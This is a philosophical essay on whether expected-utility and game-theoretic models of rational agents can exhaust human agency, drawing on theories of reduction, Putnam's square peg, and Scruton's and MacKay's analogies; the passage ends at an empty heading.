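# Whether mathematical models of rational agents can exhaust human agency

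## What a mathematical model of a rational agent says

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit with what the agent wants and believes. Game theory extends it to several agents whose choices affect one another. Both fields describe a human being only as a separate agent with options, beliefs, preferences and a rule for choosing. Could such a description ever be a complete account of human agency?

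A rational-agent model describes a chooser mathematically in terms of its options, beliefs, preferences and a rule of choice, usually to maximise expected utility. The standard example is expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatised in the 1940s. Many later models of choice extend it or relax one of its assumptions, so it is worth stating in full.

### Options, outcomes, lotteries and preferences

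An option is something the agent can choose, and an outcome is a possible result of that choice. Taking the early train is an option; arriving on time and arriving an hour late are outcomes. When the outcome depends on chance and the probabilities are known, the option is a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. An outcome that is sure to happen also counts as a lottery, in which that outcome has probability one. The prizes of a lottery can themselves be lotteries. The theory treats a two-stage lottery as equal to the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities, so a 50% chance of getting a 50% chance at a prize is equal to a 25% chance at the prize.

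Preference is a relation between two options. The notation L ≽ M means that the person finds L at least as good as M. If L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not, she strictly prefers L to M, written L ≻ M. If both hold, she is indifferent between them, written L ∼ M.

Theorists disagree about what the symbol ≽ stands for in the person. Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition say it stands for choices, so that preferring L to M is just being disposed to pick L when both are on offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better or more worth choosing, and this judgement then explains the choice. The mathematics is the same under both interpretations, but the interpretation affects what one can claim with it.

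### The four axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result rests on four conditions. In each, L, M and N are any lotteries, and pL + (1−p)N is the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.

- *Completeness*: L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The person can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Her preferences do not run in a circle.
- *Continuity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is some probability p such that pL + (1−p)N ∼ M. Some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good to her as the thing in between.
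- *Independence*: for any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, does not change which side she prefers.

On the revealed-preference reading, completeness is almost trivially satisfied, since a person facing two options has to do something. On the judgement reading it is a strong assumption, because it requires each of us to have an answer to questions such as whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether an idealisation that treats completeness as valid is appropriate or even convenient, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017).

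Continuity also seems wrong to some people at first. Suppose the best outcome is gaining ten dollars, the middle one is nothing happening, and the worst is death. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars. But the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

Suppose two gambles on a coin toss bring the same prize on tails. Independence requires your preference between them to depend only on what happens on heads, because only that can give you a reason to prefer one to the other. This is the condition that experimental subjects most famously violate, beginning with the choices that the French economist Maurice Allais put to people in the early 1950s.

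The theorem is this. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x),

where L(x) is the probability of outcome x in lottery L and the sums run over all outcomes. Each sum is an expected utility: the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The function u is a utility function, and a result of this form is a representation theorem, because it shows that anyone whose preferences have a certain structure can be represented as maximising expected utility. The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians to that field, still presents it as the classical reason for expecting agents to look like utility maximisers, and he words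 the conclusion carefully: the preferences behave *as if* they were maximising something.

The proof is mostly a construction of the utilities. The best outcome gets the value 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, for every outcome x in between there is a probability u(x) such that the person is indifferent between having x for sure and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability u(x) and the worst otherwise. By independence, replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble doesn't change the lottery's place in her ranking. After all the replacements, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the total chance of the best one is the sum of each prize's probability times its u, which is the lottery's expected utility. A person who satisfies the axioms prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

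The agent doesn't need to have a number in mind at any step. The theorist constructs the utilities from her preferences, and how much this construction shows about her mind is a separate question.

### A worked example

Suppose Ana has three possible evenings: A, a concert; B, dinner with friends; C, staying at home. She prefers A to B and B to C. That ordering alone leaves open whether dinner is nearly as good to her as the concert or barely better than home. To find out, offer her a gamble between the concert and home and vary the odds. She turns out to be indifferent between dinner for certain and a 70% chance of the concert (otherwise home). Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Then

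u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

From this one measurement we can predict how Ana will choose between two options she has not yet been offered. Option X is a 50% chance of the concert, otherwise home. Option Y is an 80% chance of dinner, otherwise home. The expected utility of X is 0.5, and that of Y is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so Ana takes Y if she satisfies the axioms. We can reach the same answer without utility. Dinner is worth a 70% chance of the concert to her, so an 80% chance of dinner is worth a 56% chance of the concert, which is better than the 50% chance X gives her. If she takes X instead, either her preferences have changed since the measurement, the description of the options left out something that matters to her, or she violates an axiom.

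The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 20 leaves every comparison unchanged. A nonlinear transformation, such as squaring, keeps the three evenings in the same order but makes the prediction wrong.

| | u | 10u + 20 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert (A) | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Dinner (B) | 0.7 | 27 | 0.49 |
| Home (C) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Option X (50% A, 50% C) | 0.5 | 25 | 0.5 |
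| Option Y (80% B, 20% C) | 0.56 | 25.6 | 0.392 |

Utility is unique only up to a positive linear rescaling. If u represents Ana's preferences through expected values, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are likewise two scales for the same temperatures. "Dinner has utility 0.7" therefore means nothing by itself. Every permitted rescaling preserves the ratios of differences in utility, so dinner always lies seven tenths of the way up from home to the concert.

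The numbers therefore cannot be used to compare one person with another. Ben may have the same three preferences and the same 70% point as Ana, but the concert may be the highlight of his year and only the least dull of her options. Their choices among these lotteries would not show this difference.

Utility represents a person's preferences, not a quantity of pleasure. Economists took much of their idea of utility from the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who did use it to mean a quantity of pleasure. In *Rationality*, the economists Blume and Easley (2007) trace how economists dropped that meaning over the half century up to the 1930s, as they realised they could derive the properties of demand from the order of people's preferences alone. A utility maximiser need not be hedonistic or selfish. If Ana would rather give her concert ticket to a friend, her utility function includes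 that preference along with the rest.

### Where beliefs come in

Ana's gambles came with their probabilities attached. Most of life does not, and a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella has to rely on her own estimate of the weather. Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his version an option is an act, which yields a particular outcome in each possible state of the world. The expected utility of an act f is

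U(f) = Σ P(s)·u(f(s)),

where P(s) is how probable the agent takes the state s to be and f(s) is what she gets from the act if s is the actual state.

An agent might value a dry walk without an umbrella at 1, a walk with an umbrella at 0.8 in any weather, and a wet walk without one at 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 and taking it has 0.8, so she takes it. Below a 20% chance of rain, she should leave it behind.

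Savage's representation theorem covers both halves of this calculation, which makes it more surprising. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy his six axioms, they fix a single probability function P, and also a utility function up to the choice of zero and unit. The theorem relies on the idea that bets are evidence of beliefs. If you would rather stake a prize on heads than stake the same prize on tails, you presumably think heads more likely. With enough such comparisons, over a rich enough set of acts, Savage could recover the whole of P. A rational-agent model in his style thus represents both what a person believes and what she wants, and both get their content from her preferences.

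### Two agents

In game theory, the uncertain state of the world includes what other agents will do. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. Ana and Ben each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives their utilities, Ana's first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

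Suppose Ana thinks Ben will cooperate with probability q. Her expected utility is 3q if she cooperates and 5q + 1(1−q), or 1 + 4q, if she defects. Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive for any q. So no belief about Ben could make cooperation the better choice for her, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for him. Both defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which each player's choice is best given a correct belief about what the others do.

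The models do not assume selfishness, though readers often take the example as proof that they do. Suppose the figures are hundreds of euros and each player cares about the other's money exactly as much as their own. Each player's utility is then the sum of the two figures in a cell: 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. Cooperating is now better for Ana whether Ben cooperates (6 against 5) or defects (5 against 2). The dilemma disappears even though the sums of money are unchanged, because it depended on what the two players wanted.

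### What "discrete" assumes

Caring about Ben changes Ana's numbers in the table, but the two are still separate players, each with their own options. In every model so far, the chooser is a discrete agent, meaning one countable unit with a fixed boundary and a single set of preferences.

The least conspicuous part of the assumption is that the agent is one unit. The modeller counts the players before the analysis begins, and each player makes one choice at a time. A player need not be a single person, since economists also model firms and households this way. But whatever the player is, the model includes no one within that player who might have chosen differently.

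The formalism that Levine uses draws an explicit boundary between the agent and the world. At each step the world is in some hidden state. The agent receives an observation, which is a noisy and partial function of that state, and chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the old one, the action and chance. The agent and the world affect each other only through these observations and actions, so anything outside the agent, such as a sister's advice, can reach her only as something she observes.

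The verdict for defection in a one-off prisoner's dilemma depends on this separation. As Levine points out, it holds when the players are opaque to each other. If they are instead computer programs that can read each other's code, a simple program does better by cooperating when the opponent's code is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and no defector can exploit it. People are not wholly opaque to each other either, since they can partly read one another's intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and the like.

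Blume and Easley define a single set of preferences as one ordering over all possible objects of choice, which does not depend on which objects are available or on the context of choice. If Ana prefers dinner to staying at home when those are her only options, she still does when the concert becomes a third. Her ranking is also the same at work as among her family, unless the modeller makes "at work" and "among family" part of the outcomes.

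The agent in the model is discrete but not isolated, because society can shape what goes on inside the agent's boundary. Economists generally hold that social phenomena must be explained through the actions and motives of individuals, but, as Blume and Easley observe, few of them claim that individuals arrive fully formed. In game theory, the analysis has to determine, among other things, a player's beliefs about the others, and these depend on the whole population of players.

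### Three claims one can make with a model

Theorists have used this theorem about preferences to make three quite different claims about people, none of which follows from the theorem alone.

A descriptive claim is that people behave as the model predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on descriptive theory distinguishes a cautious version of this claim from a bold one. The cautious version is that one can describe people as if they attached utilities and probabilities to things and ranked their options accordingly. The bold version is that people fit this description because they really have degrees of belief and desire, which they know from introspection and which determine what they choose. Economists tend to endorse the cautious version but rely on the bold one in their work. As Blume and Easley put it, the official doctrine is that rationality is only consistency of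 choice, but an economist who explains a market by its traders' motives needs those motives to be real.

The most obvious objection to the classical picture is to its descriptive claim. Levine calls it a serious drawback that the picture assumes unlimited computation, because the agent has to revise its beliefs exactly with every observation and then find the best plan in a space that grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are a hundred billion billion sequences to compare. Defenders can reply that nobody thinks people do these sums, and Blume and Easley say that only a straw man set up by critics of rationality believes the mind runs a utility-maximising algorithm. That reply is fair, but it does not save the claim that people choose as if they did the sums. Someone who wanted only to win at chess, and who chose as an unlimited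 calculator would, would never throw away a won position, but grandmasters do. People's computational limits affect their choices, which is why economists developed theories of bounded rationality, and why neuroscientists developed the rival approach that Levine sets beside the classical one, in which an agent is a predictor making do with approximate beliefs.

A normative claim is that people ought to choose in accordance with the model, whether or not they do. The usual argument for transitivity is normative. Suppose Ana strictly prefers the concert to dinner, dinner to staying at home, and staying at home to the concert. If she holds an invitation to dinner, she will pay a euro to exchange it for the concert, another to exchange the concert for staying at home, and a third to exchange that for dinner. She preferred each exchange to keeping what she had, but she ends up where she started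 with three euros less. Decision theorists call this a money pump. It shows that Ana is instrumentally irrational, because she is taking bad means to her own ends, and the argument works the same way whatever her ends are.

Teachers of economics often use money pumps to justify assuming that real consumers have transitive preferences. Blume and Easley rightly object that "you would not fall into this trap" is advice and cannot establish a fact about anyone. One factual argument, which Levine gives for agents in general and Blume and Easley give for traders in financial markets, is that competition eliminates those who can be exploited. This is somewhat plausible where exploiters exist and losers drop out, but few people choose their friends or how to spend their evenings under such pressure.

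The constitutive claim is that to be an agent is to fit the model. On this view, expected utility theory is part of an account of what it is to have beliefs and desires at all, rather than a prediction or a piece of advice. Savage took a step in this direction when he *defined* a person's finding one event more probable than another in terms of her preferences between bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory describes a broader view of the same kind, on which the theory is a principle for organising an agent's preferences so that one can say what she believes and wants, not a standard she may pass or fail. Levine also discusses utility maximisation when asking what an agent is, as one of two possible starting points for a mathematical definition.

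The question of exhaustion is most pressing for the constitutive claim, which holds that being an agent simply consists in having preferences that fit the model. If this is right, a description of Ana's options, beliefs, preferences and rule of choice covers everything about her as an agent, though it may omit other facts about her, such as her height. The claim is therefore false if the description leaves out even one feature of her agency. An economist who holds only that shoppers behave roughly as the model predicts can accept that there is more to shoppers than the model describes. So can a philosopher who holds only that preferences ought to be transitive, since a standard for choosing well need not describe everything about the person choosing.

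## Being reducible and being exhaustively explained

Reducing a thing to something simpler can leave parts of it unexplained. Philosophers of science have distinguished several meanings of "reduce" since the 1940s, and this is true on all of them. People tend to assume otherwise when they make the common complaint that the constitutive claim reduces a human being to a set of preferences. A rational-agent model also probably doesn't reduce anyone in the first place.

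### The senses of reduction

To reduce one thing or theory to another is to show that it is nothing over and above the other. This does not usually make the reduced thing unreal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* points out, if thoughts reduce to brain states, and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too. Phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off, was eliminated rather than reduced. Chemists concluded that it did not exist and explained burning by oxygen instead.

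The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who began the modern debate in 1949, held that one theory reduces to another if its laws can be logically derived from the other's. His best-known example concerns heat. The ideal gas law is pV = NkT, where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its temperature, N the number of its molecules and k a constant of nature. This law should follow from ordinary mechanics applied to molecules.

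Imagine N molecules of mass m in a cubical box with sides of length L. A molecule moving towards one wall at speed w bounces off, which changes its momentum by 2mw, and it returns to the same wall after a time 2L/w. So on average it pushes on the wall with a force of mw²/L. Dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of mw²/V, and the total pressure is N times the average of this. Since the molecules move in all three dimensions alike, the average of w² is a third of the average of v², where v is a molecule's full speed. Therefore

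pV = ⅔N × (average of ½mv²).

Mechanics has no term for temperature, so no deduction from mechanics alone could end in a law about it. Nagel's remedy was the bridge law, a statement connecting a term of one theory with terms of the other. Here the bridge law is

average of ½mv² = (3/2)kT,

and substituting it into the previous line gives pV = NkT. Real gases depart slightly from this law, because their molecules attract one another and take up room. Nagel allowed for such cases by saying that a good reduction may correct the theory it reduces.

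The derivation works even if the bridge law only correlates temperature with molecular motion. But temperature could then be a separate property that accompanies the motion wherever it occurs. Many philosophers therefore require *identity*, meaning that the temperature of a gas just is the average energy of its molecules' motion, expressed on another scale, as water just is H₂O.

McGinn, in *The Futility of Reduction*, thinks "reduction" is the wrong word for such discoveries. To reduce something is to make it less, but physicists removed nothing from the world when they discovered that heat is molecular motion. He compares them to the astronomers who found that the morning star and the evening star are one planet. He also thinks the mind is a harder case than heat. A physicist can identify heat with molecular motion and leave the *sensation* of heat for someone else to explain, but nobody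 can do this with pain, because pain is the sensation.

Identity faces a further difficulty if the same kind of thing can have different physical bases, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Pain may be one type of neural event in humans and another in octopuses. If so, pain in general is identical with neither, although each particular pain may still be identical with some physical event. Philosophers often assume that a reductive explanation requires identity with a physical kind. On that assumption, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, multiply realizable kinds cannot have a reductive explanation. Some reductionists respond by proposing a separate identity for each species, so that human pain is one neural kind and octopus pain is another.

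*Supervenience* is a weaker relation than reduction. Temperature supervenes on the motions of molecules if two gases could not differ in temperature without their molecules moving differently. Nearly everyone who believes in reduction accepts supervenience, but most philosophers think supervenience is not enough for reduction. If a law of nature attached a non-physical property to every brain of a certain type, two identical brains would always share that property. It would therefore supervene on the brain, even though it would be something additional to the brain.

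The remaining sense is *reductive explanation*, which means showing how a thing's parts bring about what it does. Nagel wrote that physiologists will have explained headaches once they know in detail the physical, chemical and physiological conditions under which headaches occur. Some philosophers object that someone could know all those conditions and still not see why a headache feels as it does. They call this an explanatory gap. Others reply that if the headache is identical to the brain state, there is no connection between two things to explain.

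A person can believe that everything reduces to one basic sort of thing without expecting anyone to carry out the reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view ontological reductionism. It allows that human beings may never be clever enough to derive psychology or economics from the science of that basic thing, so something can be reducible and still remain largely unexplained.

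### What would make an explanation exhaustive

An exhaustive explanation answers every question about what a thing is and why it is so. Nobody has such an explanation of anything if "every question" is taken without limit, so a claim of exhaustiveness only makes sense relative to a set of questions. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a useful pair of questions in his notes on *Reductionism*. If someone asks him why chalk is white, he can talk about the optical properties of calcium carbonate, photons and the cells of the eye. But suppose he uses the chalk to write a matrix, a rectangular array of numbers, and someone asks why it has no inverse. If its rows are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the answer is that the second row is a multiple of the first, which would be equally true if the matrix were written in ink. Shalizi, who defends a moderate reductionism, wonders whether this answer is an explanation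 at all, since it may only remind us of what the definitions already contain. Whether or not it counts as an explanation, it correctly answers a question to which the chemistry of chalk is irrelevant.

Claims that an account is exhaustive also vary in strength. The weakest is that the account predicts everything a thing will do. A stronger claim is that it explains everything the thing does, leaving no "why" question open. Good prediction does not require explanation, since sailors had usable tide tables, compiled from past records, long before Newton explained tides by the pull of the moon and the sun.

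The strongest claim is that the account completely describes what the thing is. For example, physics might in principle explain every movement of a ten-euro note. But it is a ten-euro note because a central bank issued it and people accept it as payment. A description that mentioned only particles would not explicitly state either fact, even if the particles of the whole society determined that both were true.

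In the case of Ana and her three possible evenings, the weakest claim would be that the model predicts all her choices. A stronger claim would be that it explains why she makes them. The constitutive claim is of the strongest kind, but it covers only questions about agency.

### The square peg

In *Philosophy and our Mental Life* (1975), reprinted in Moser and Trout's *Contemporary Materialism* (1995), the philosopher Hilary Putnam describes a rigid board with two holes, a square one inch high and a circle one inch across. A rigid cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch high, fits through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam asks what explains this.

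The peg is a cube 15/16 of an inch on a side, so it passes through the square hole with 1/16 of an inch to spare. It can't enter the round hole end-on, because the diagonal of its square face is √2 × 15/16, or about 1.326 inches, and the hole is only 1 inch across. Turning the peg doesn't help. At some moment on the way through, the plane of the hole must cut the peg through its centre, and any slice through the centre of a cube is at least as large in area as one of its faces. Each face has an area of about 0.879 square inches, which is more than the hole's area of about 0.785.

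Someone could instead describe the peg as a lattice of roughly 10²⁴ atoms. They would use quantum mechanics to show why the lattice holds together, compute all its possible trajectories, and find that at least one leads through the square hole and none through the round one. Putnam denies that this deduction is an explanation. If people insist on calling it one, he says, it is "just a terrible explanation", because it hides the few facts that matter: the shapes, the sizes and the rigidity. The deduction also applies to only one peg, since no other will ever have exactly this arrangement of atoms. The geometrical explanation works for pegs of oak or steel, and would work for a peg of continuous matter with no atoms. A carpenter could also use it to work out that a cube will go into the round hole end-on if its sides are no longer than 1/√2 inches, or about 0.707.

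Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, argues that the particle description does explain the result, only in more detail than Putnam wants. He contrasts it with the suggestion that the peg fits one hole and not the other because it is green, which explains nothing, since colour plays no causal part. Other particles would have led to the same result if the sizes and shapes had been the same, but these particles, arranged in this way, determine the sizes and shapes, and therefore which hole the peg fits.

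Sober adds that choosing between breadth and detail is a matter of taste, and that one sometimes needs detail. Suppose cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, each found in half of all cigarettes, and that one gives a smoker a 20% chance of lung cancer and the other 4% (the figures are invented). Someone who knew only that a man smoked would put his chance at 12%, which is wrong whichever carcinogen he inhaled. The two carcinogens might also tend to cause different tumours that need different treatments, so an oncologist who followed Putnam and ignored the chemistry would be making a mistake.

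The chemistry matters there because the two kinds of smoke have different effects. But if two pegs are equally rigid and the same size, differences between their atoms don't affect which hole they fit. Haug argues in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details* that leaving such details out makes an explanation objectively better, even if every peg had to be made of one material. If a loud utterance of the word "shatter" breaks a wine glass, an explanation should mention the sound's pitch and loudness and omit the word's meaning. Sober could reply that the meaning, like the colour green, played no causal role, whereas the pegs' atoms did.

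Philosophers still dispute whether the geometrical explanation is better, but the question of exhaustiveness doesn't depend on the answer. Sober himself suggests that an ideally complete explanation of such an event might include the large-scale story, the small-scale story and an account of how they are connected. On that view, the particle description alone is incomplete. It implies what this peg will do, but it doesn't identify the features responsible or cover other pegs.

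### Working back up from the laws

A reductionist may say that anyone with enough computing power could extract the geometry from the particle description. The physicist Philip Anderson addressed a general version of this claim in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything reduces to simple fundamental laws but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and "reconstruct the universe". He argued that the scale and complexity of large systems prevent it, and that new properties appear at each level of complexity. He considered the study of these properties as fundamental as any other research.

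Anderson's main example was broken symmetry, in which a large collection of simple objects lacks a symmetry that the laws governing them have. The laws that govern atoms favour no direction in space, but a crystal splits more easily along some planes than others. This is a strong argument about what scientists can work out, but it gives no reason to think that anything beyond the atoms is at work in the crystal, and Anderson did not claim otherwise.

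Putnam argues that even an intellect that could calculate the motion of every particle could not derive economics from the laws of physics alone. It would also need to know which particles were where at some moment, and those facts are accidental from the point of view of physics. With them, it might be able to predict that a market will reach an equilibrium price, but Putnam thinks a few chapters of von Neumann would teach us far more about why markets do so.

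The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related distinction in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) between good and greedy reductionism. Good reductionists think that everything can be explained in terms of simpler things, without miracles at any step. Greedy reductionists, in their hurry, skip whole levels of theory to connect everything directly to the lowest. Shalizi has the same distinction in mind when he says that one should not use Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, to explain even the ricochet of a football off a goalpost. He recommends proceeding piece by piece, because excessive reduction produces hypotheses that are hard to use and test.

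A greedy reductionist would explain Ana's dinner with friends only by the movement of ions through the membranes of her neurons. A good reductionist would expect her fondness for her friends to be explainable in terms of memory and emotion, and these in terms of the brain. Her fondness would remain part of the account at every stage.

### Models leave detail out

A reduction moves to finer detail, such as from temperature to molecules or from a headache to physiology, whereas a model leaves detail out. Haug discusses a sphere that spins as it travels in a straight line. An equation for its motion along the line gives its position at any moment but omits the spin. Someone who uses the equation does not thereby reduce the sphere to that motion or deny that it spins.

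The model of Ana's evenings leaves things out in the same way. It contains less than a friend could say about her and far less than a neuroscientist could. To reduce her preferences, someone would have to show what they consist in, perhaps something in her brain, and the model contains nothing about that. Putnam points out that an electronic computer, a machine made of cogs and a group of clerks with paper and pencils can all carry out the same program. Similarly, one utility function can describe a person, a household or a firm.

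Economists in the revealed-preference tradition do propose a reduction, of preferences to dispositions to choose, but the model does not depend on it.

When Putnam compares economics with physics, von Neumann's theory is the higher-level description, like the geometry of the peg. The complaint that decision theory reduces people thus seems to use "reduce" in McGinn's dictionary sense of making something less. Modelling Ana makes the description of her smaller, but it would make Ana herself smaller only if nothing outside the description belonged to her agency. That is the constitutive claim, which needs its own defence.

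A description can omit almost everything about a thing and still be exactly true of it. Franklin (2021), in *‘Let no-one ignorant of geometry…’*, uses the bridges of Königsberg as a parallel to objective truths in ethics. In the early eighteenth century, seven bridges connected two islands and the two banks of the city's river. The citizens noticed that nobody could cross all seven in one walk without crossing some bridge twice, and the mathematician Leonhard Euler proved them right.

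Whenever a walker arrives at a piece of land and leaves it again, she uses up two of its bridges. So if she is to cross every bridge exactly once, every piece of land must have an even number of bridges, except perhaps those where she starts and finishes. In Königsberg, one island had five bridges, and the other island and both banks had three each. All four pieces of land had an odd number, so no such walk was possible.

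Franklin stresses that the proof applies to the bridges themselves, not to an idealised version of them. It requires only that the land and the bridges were connected as described and that the walker had no other way across, and both were literally true. Rebuilding all seven stone bridges in steel would not change the result, but adding an eighth between any two of the four pieces of land would make the walk possible. The proof is exhaustive on the question of whether anyone could take the walk, but it does not explain why the people of Königsberg wanted to, or which way any of them turned at the first bridge.

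Other mathematics fits its objects only approximately. No unit of length, however small, goes into both the side and the diagonal of a perfect square a whole number of times. Franklin observes that this has no meaning for a square drawn on a board, which is only roughly square. Similarly, no real gas obeys the ideal gas law perfectly.

Rational-agent models contain both kinds of mathematics. Some of their claims can be literally true, such as that Ana has three options tonight and prefers dinner to staying at home, just as it was literally true that Königsberg had seven bridges. Others are idealisations, such as that she can compare any two lotteries, or that her indifference between dinner and the gamble lies at exactly 70% and not somewhere between 65% and 75%. An objector can therefore make two separate criticisms, that the model leaves things out and that some of what it includes is only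 approximately true. Better measurement of Ana's preferences might help with the second, but it would not add anything the model omits.

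## The comparison with a painting and its chemistry

Someone who thinks a person is more than a set of preferences might compare the person to a painting, which is more than its paint. The English philosopher Roger Scruton developed this comparison in several books and essays. He used it against people who hoped that brain science and evolutionary biology would replace our ordinary ways of talking about persons. He did not have decision theory in mind, so even if the comparison works against his opponents, it may not work against a rational-agent model.

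### The face and the pigments

In a passage from *On Human Nature* (2017), quoted in Gary Gutting's 2017 *Commonweal* review, Scruton begins by noting that a painter makes a physical object by physical means. When we look at the canvas, we see lines and areas of paint, but we may also see a face with smiling eyes. The face is really there, and the painter has nothing more to add to produce it once every patch of colour is in place.

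Someone could describe all the patches without mentioning a face. In *My Brain and I*, Scruton (2014) imagines a computer that turns a digital file into a picture of a woman on a screen. A programmer could describe the whole process in terms of the hardware and the instructions for each pixel, and never refer to the woman. Scruton thinks that Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* conveys Plato's theory of erotic love, in which desire draws us away from bodies towards beauty itself, and no list of pixels contains that theory. However closely someone looks at the face of Venus, they will not learn what the pigments are made of. To learn that, they have to stop looking at the face and analyse the pigments.

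Scruton then says that a person is related to a human organism as the face in a picture is related to the paint. The person is not a soul added to a body. But a neuroscientist's description of the organism would be about neurons and synapses, and would not include words such as "I", "choose" and "responsible".

Scruton calls his position *cognitive dualism*. Unlike Descartes, who held that mind and body are two substances, Scruton thinks there is one world, which we can understand in two ways. According to First Things' *Dualism and Teleology*, he calls these the way of explanation, in which we look for causes and laws, and the way of understanding, in which we look for reasons and meanings. If a friend misses dinner and we ask her why, we usually want a reason that she is prepared to defend. Scruton also compares persons to melodies. Someone who hears a melody in a series of sounds hears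 nothing besides the sounds, but she can dance to it, which she could not do if she heard only a series.

Scruton says that personhood is nothing over and above the life and behaviour in which we observe it, and also that it is not reducible to them. In the usual sense of "reducible" he would be contradicting himself, so he presumably means that nobody can translate what we say about persons into the language of biology. The painting supports that claim, which is about descriptions. But by the end of the essay he goes further. He asks what the one thing is that we understand in two ways, finds that he can't identify it without using one of them, and concludes that each human being is two things, an animal and a person, though inseparable. The painting gives little support to this conclusion, because the absence of a face from a list of pigments is a fact about the list rather than about the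 painting.

Scruton admits that the analogy is imperfect. One difference that seems especially important is that a painted face needs a viewer and sees nothing itself, whereas a person is aware of herself. Scruton's main argument about persons depends on this self-awareness. He argues that if someone honestly says she is in pain, no brain scan could show that she is wrong. That argument may be good, but it doesn't depend on the comparison with a painting. It also raises the question of how to classify creatures that cannot speak about themselves. The review *On Human Nature by Roger Scruton* (2018) raises the concern that his account puts dogs, and even children, in the same class as thermostats, as things whose "intentions" have a purely causal explanation.

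### Lamps, chalk and "nothing buttery"

Donald MacKay, a Scottish scientist who worked on information theory and later on the brain, had been making similar comparisons since the early 1950s. In one of them, an electrician could account for every bulb and wire in an illuminated sign without mentioning its message. *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay 1960) uses a lamp signalling from ship to shore. A physicist could record the wavelengths and timing of the flashes completely enough to reproduce exactly what a man on the shore saw. The man, who knows the code, exclaims that the ship is in trouble, though he has not detected any light that the physicist missed.

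MacKay thinks it would be "silly" to accuse the physicist of leaving out the message, because the physicist has fully described one aspect of the signalling. The mistake, which MacKay calls "nothing buttery", is to add that there is nothing there but flashes, so that any talk of a message is superfluous. He illustrates it with a visitor who can't see why two mathematicians are arguing over a figure on a blackboard, since to him there is nothing there but chalk.

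Scruton made the same charge against the claims that the *Mona Lisa* is "nothing but" a spread of pigments and the human person "nothing but" the human animal. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Scruton on nothing buttery*, he credits the phrase "nothing buttery" to the philosopher Mary Midgley. Barclay's *Letter to the Editor* says that MacKay coined it, and MacKay was certainly using it by 1960.

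MacKay (1953), in *From Mechanism to Mind*, advises answering a reductionist by challenging the unstated assumption that an exhaustive reduction excludes every other description, rather than by disputing that the reduction is exhaustive. He says that the words of an algebra problem and the words for the ink on the page belong to different vocabularies, and that each can completely describe what is there. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, sums up the view as saying that each description is exhaustive in its own language but does not cover what the other describes. Yet when MacKay read his paper in London, the chairman, Charles Coulson, praised him for showing that such descriptions are *not* exhaustive. Coulson's example was Ben Nevis, where a climber on the north side sees rock buttresses and one on the south sees smooth grass.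 The two men were not really disagreeing, since MacKay meant that the physicist can answer every question in physical terms, and Coulson meant that no single view is enough to answer every question about the mountain.

The physicist John Cramer thinks these examples prove less than MacKay wanted. In *Science, Scientism and Christianity*, Cramer (1985) discusses another of MacKay's signs, which reads EXIT in letters cut from newspaper. Under magnification one sees only dots of ink. From further away the dots form a letter "e", then part of a page of newsprint, and finally part of the word EXIT. All these accounts of the dots are compatible. But if someone claimed that an abstract artist had carefully chosen the position of each dot, recognising the newsprint would refute him. Accounts at different levels sometimes conflict, so one has to compare them case by case. Cramer is right, and this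 limits what a list of compatible examples can show.

### Arnhart's reply

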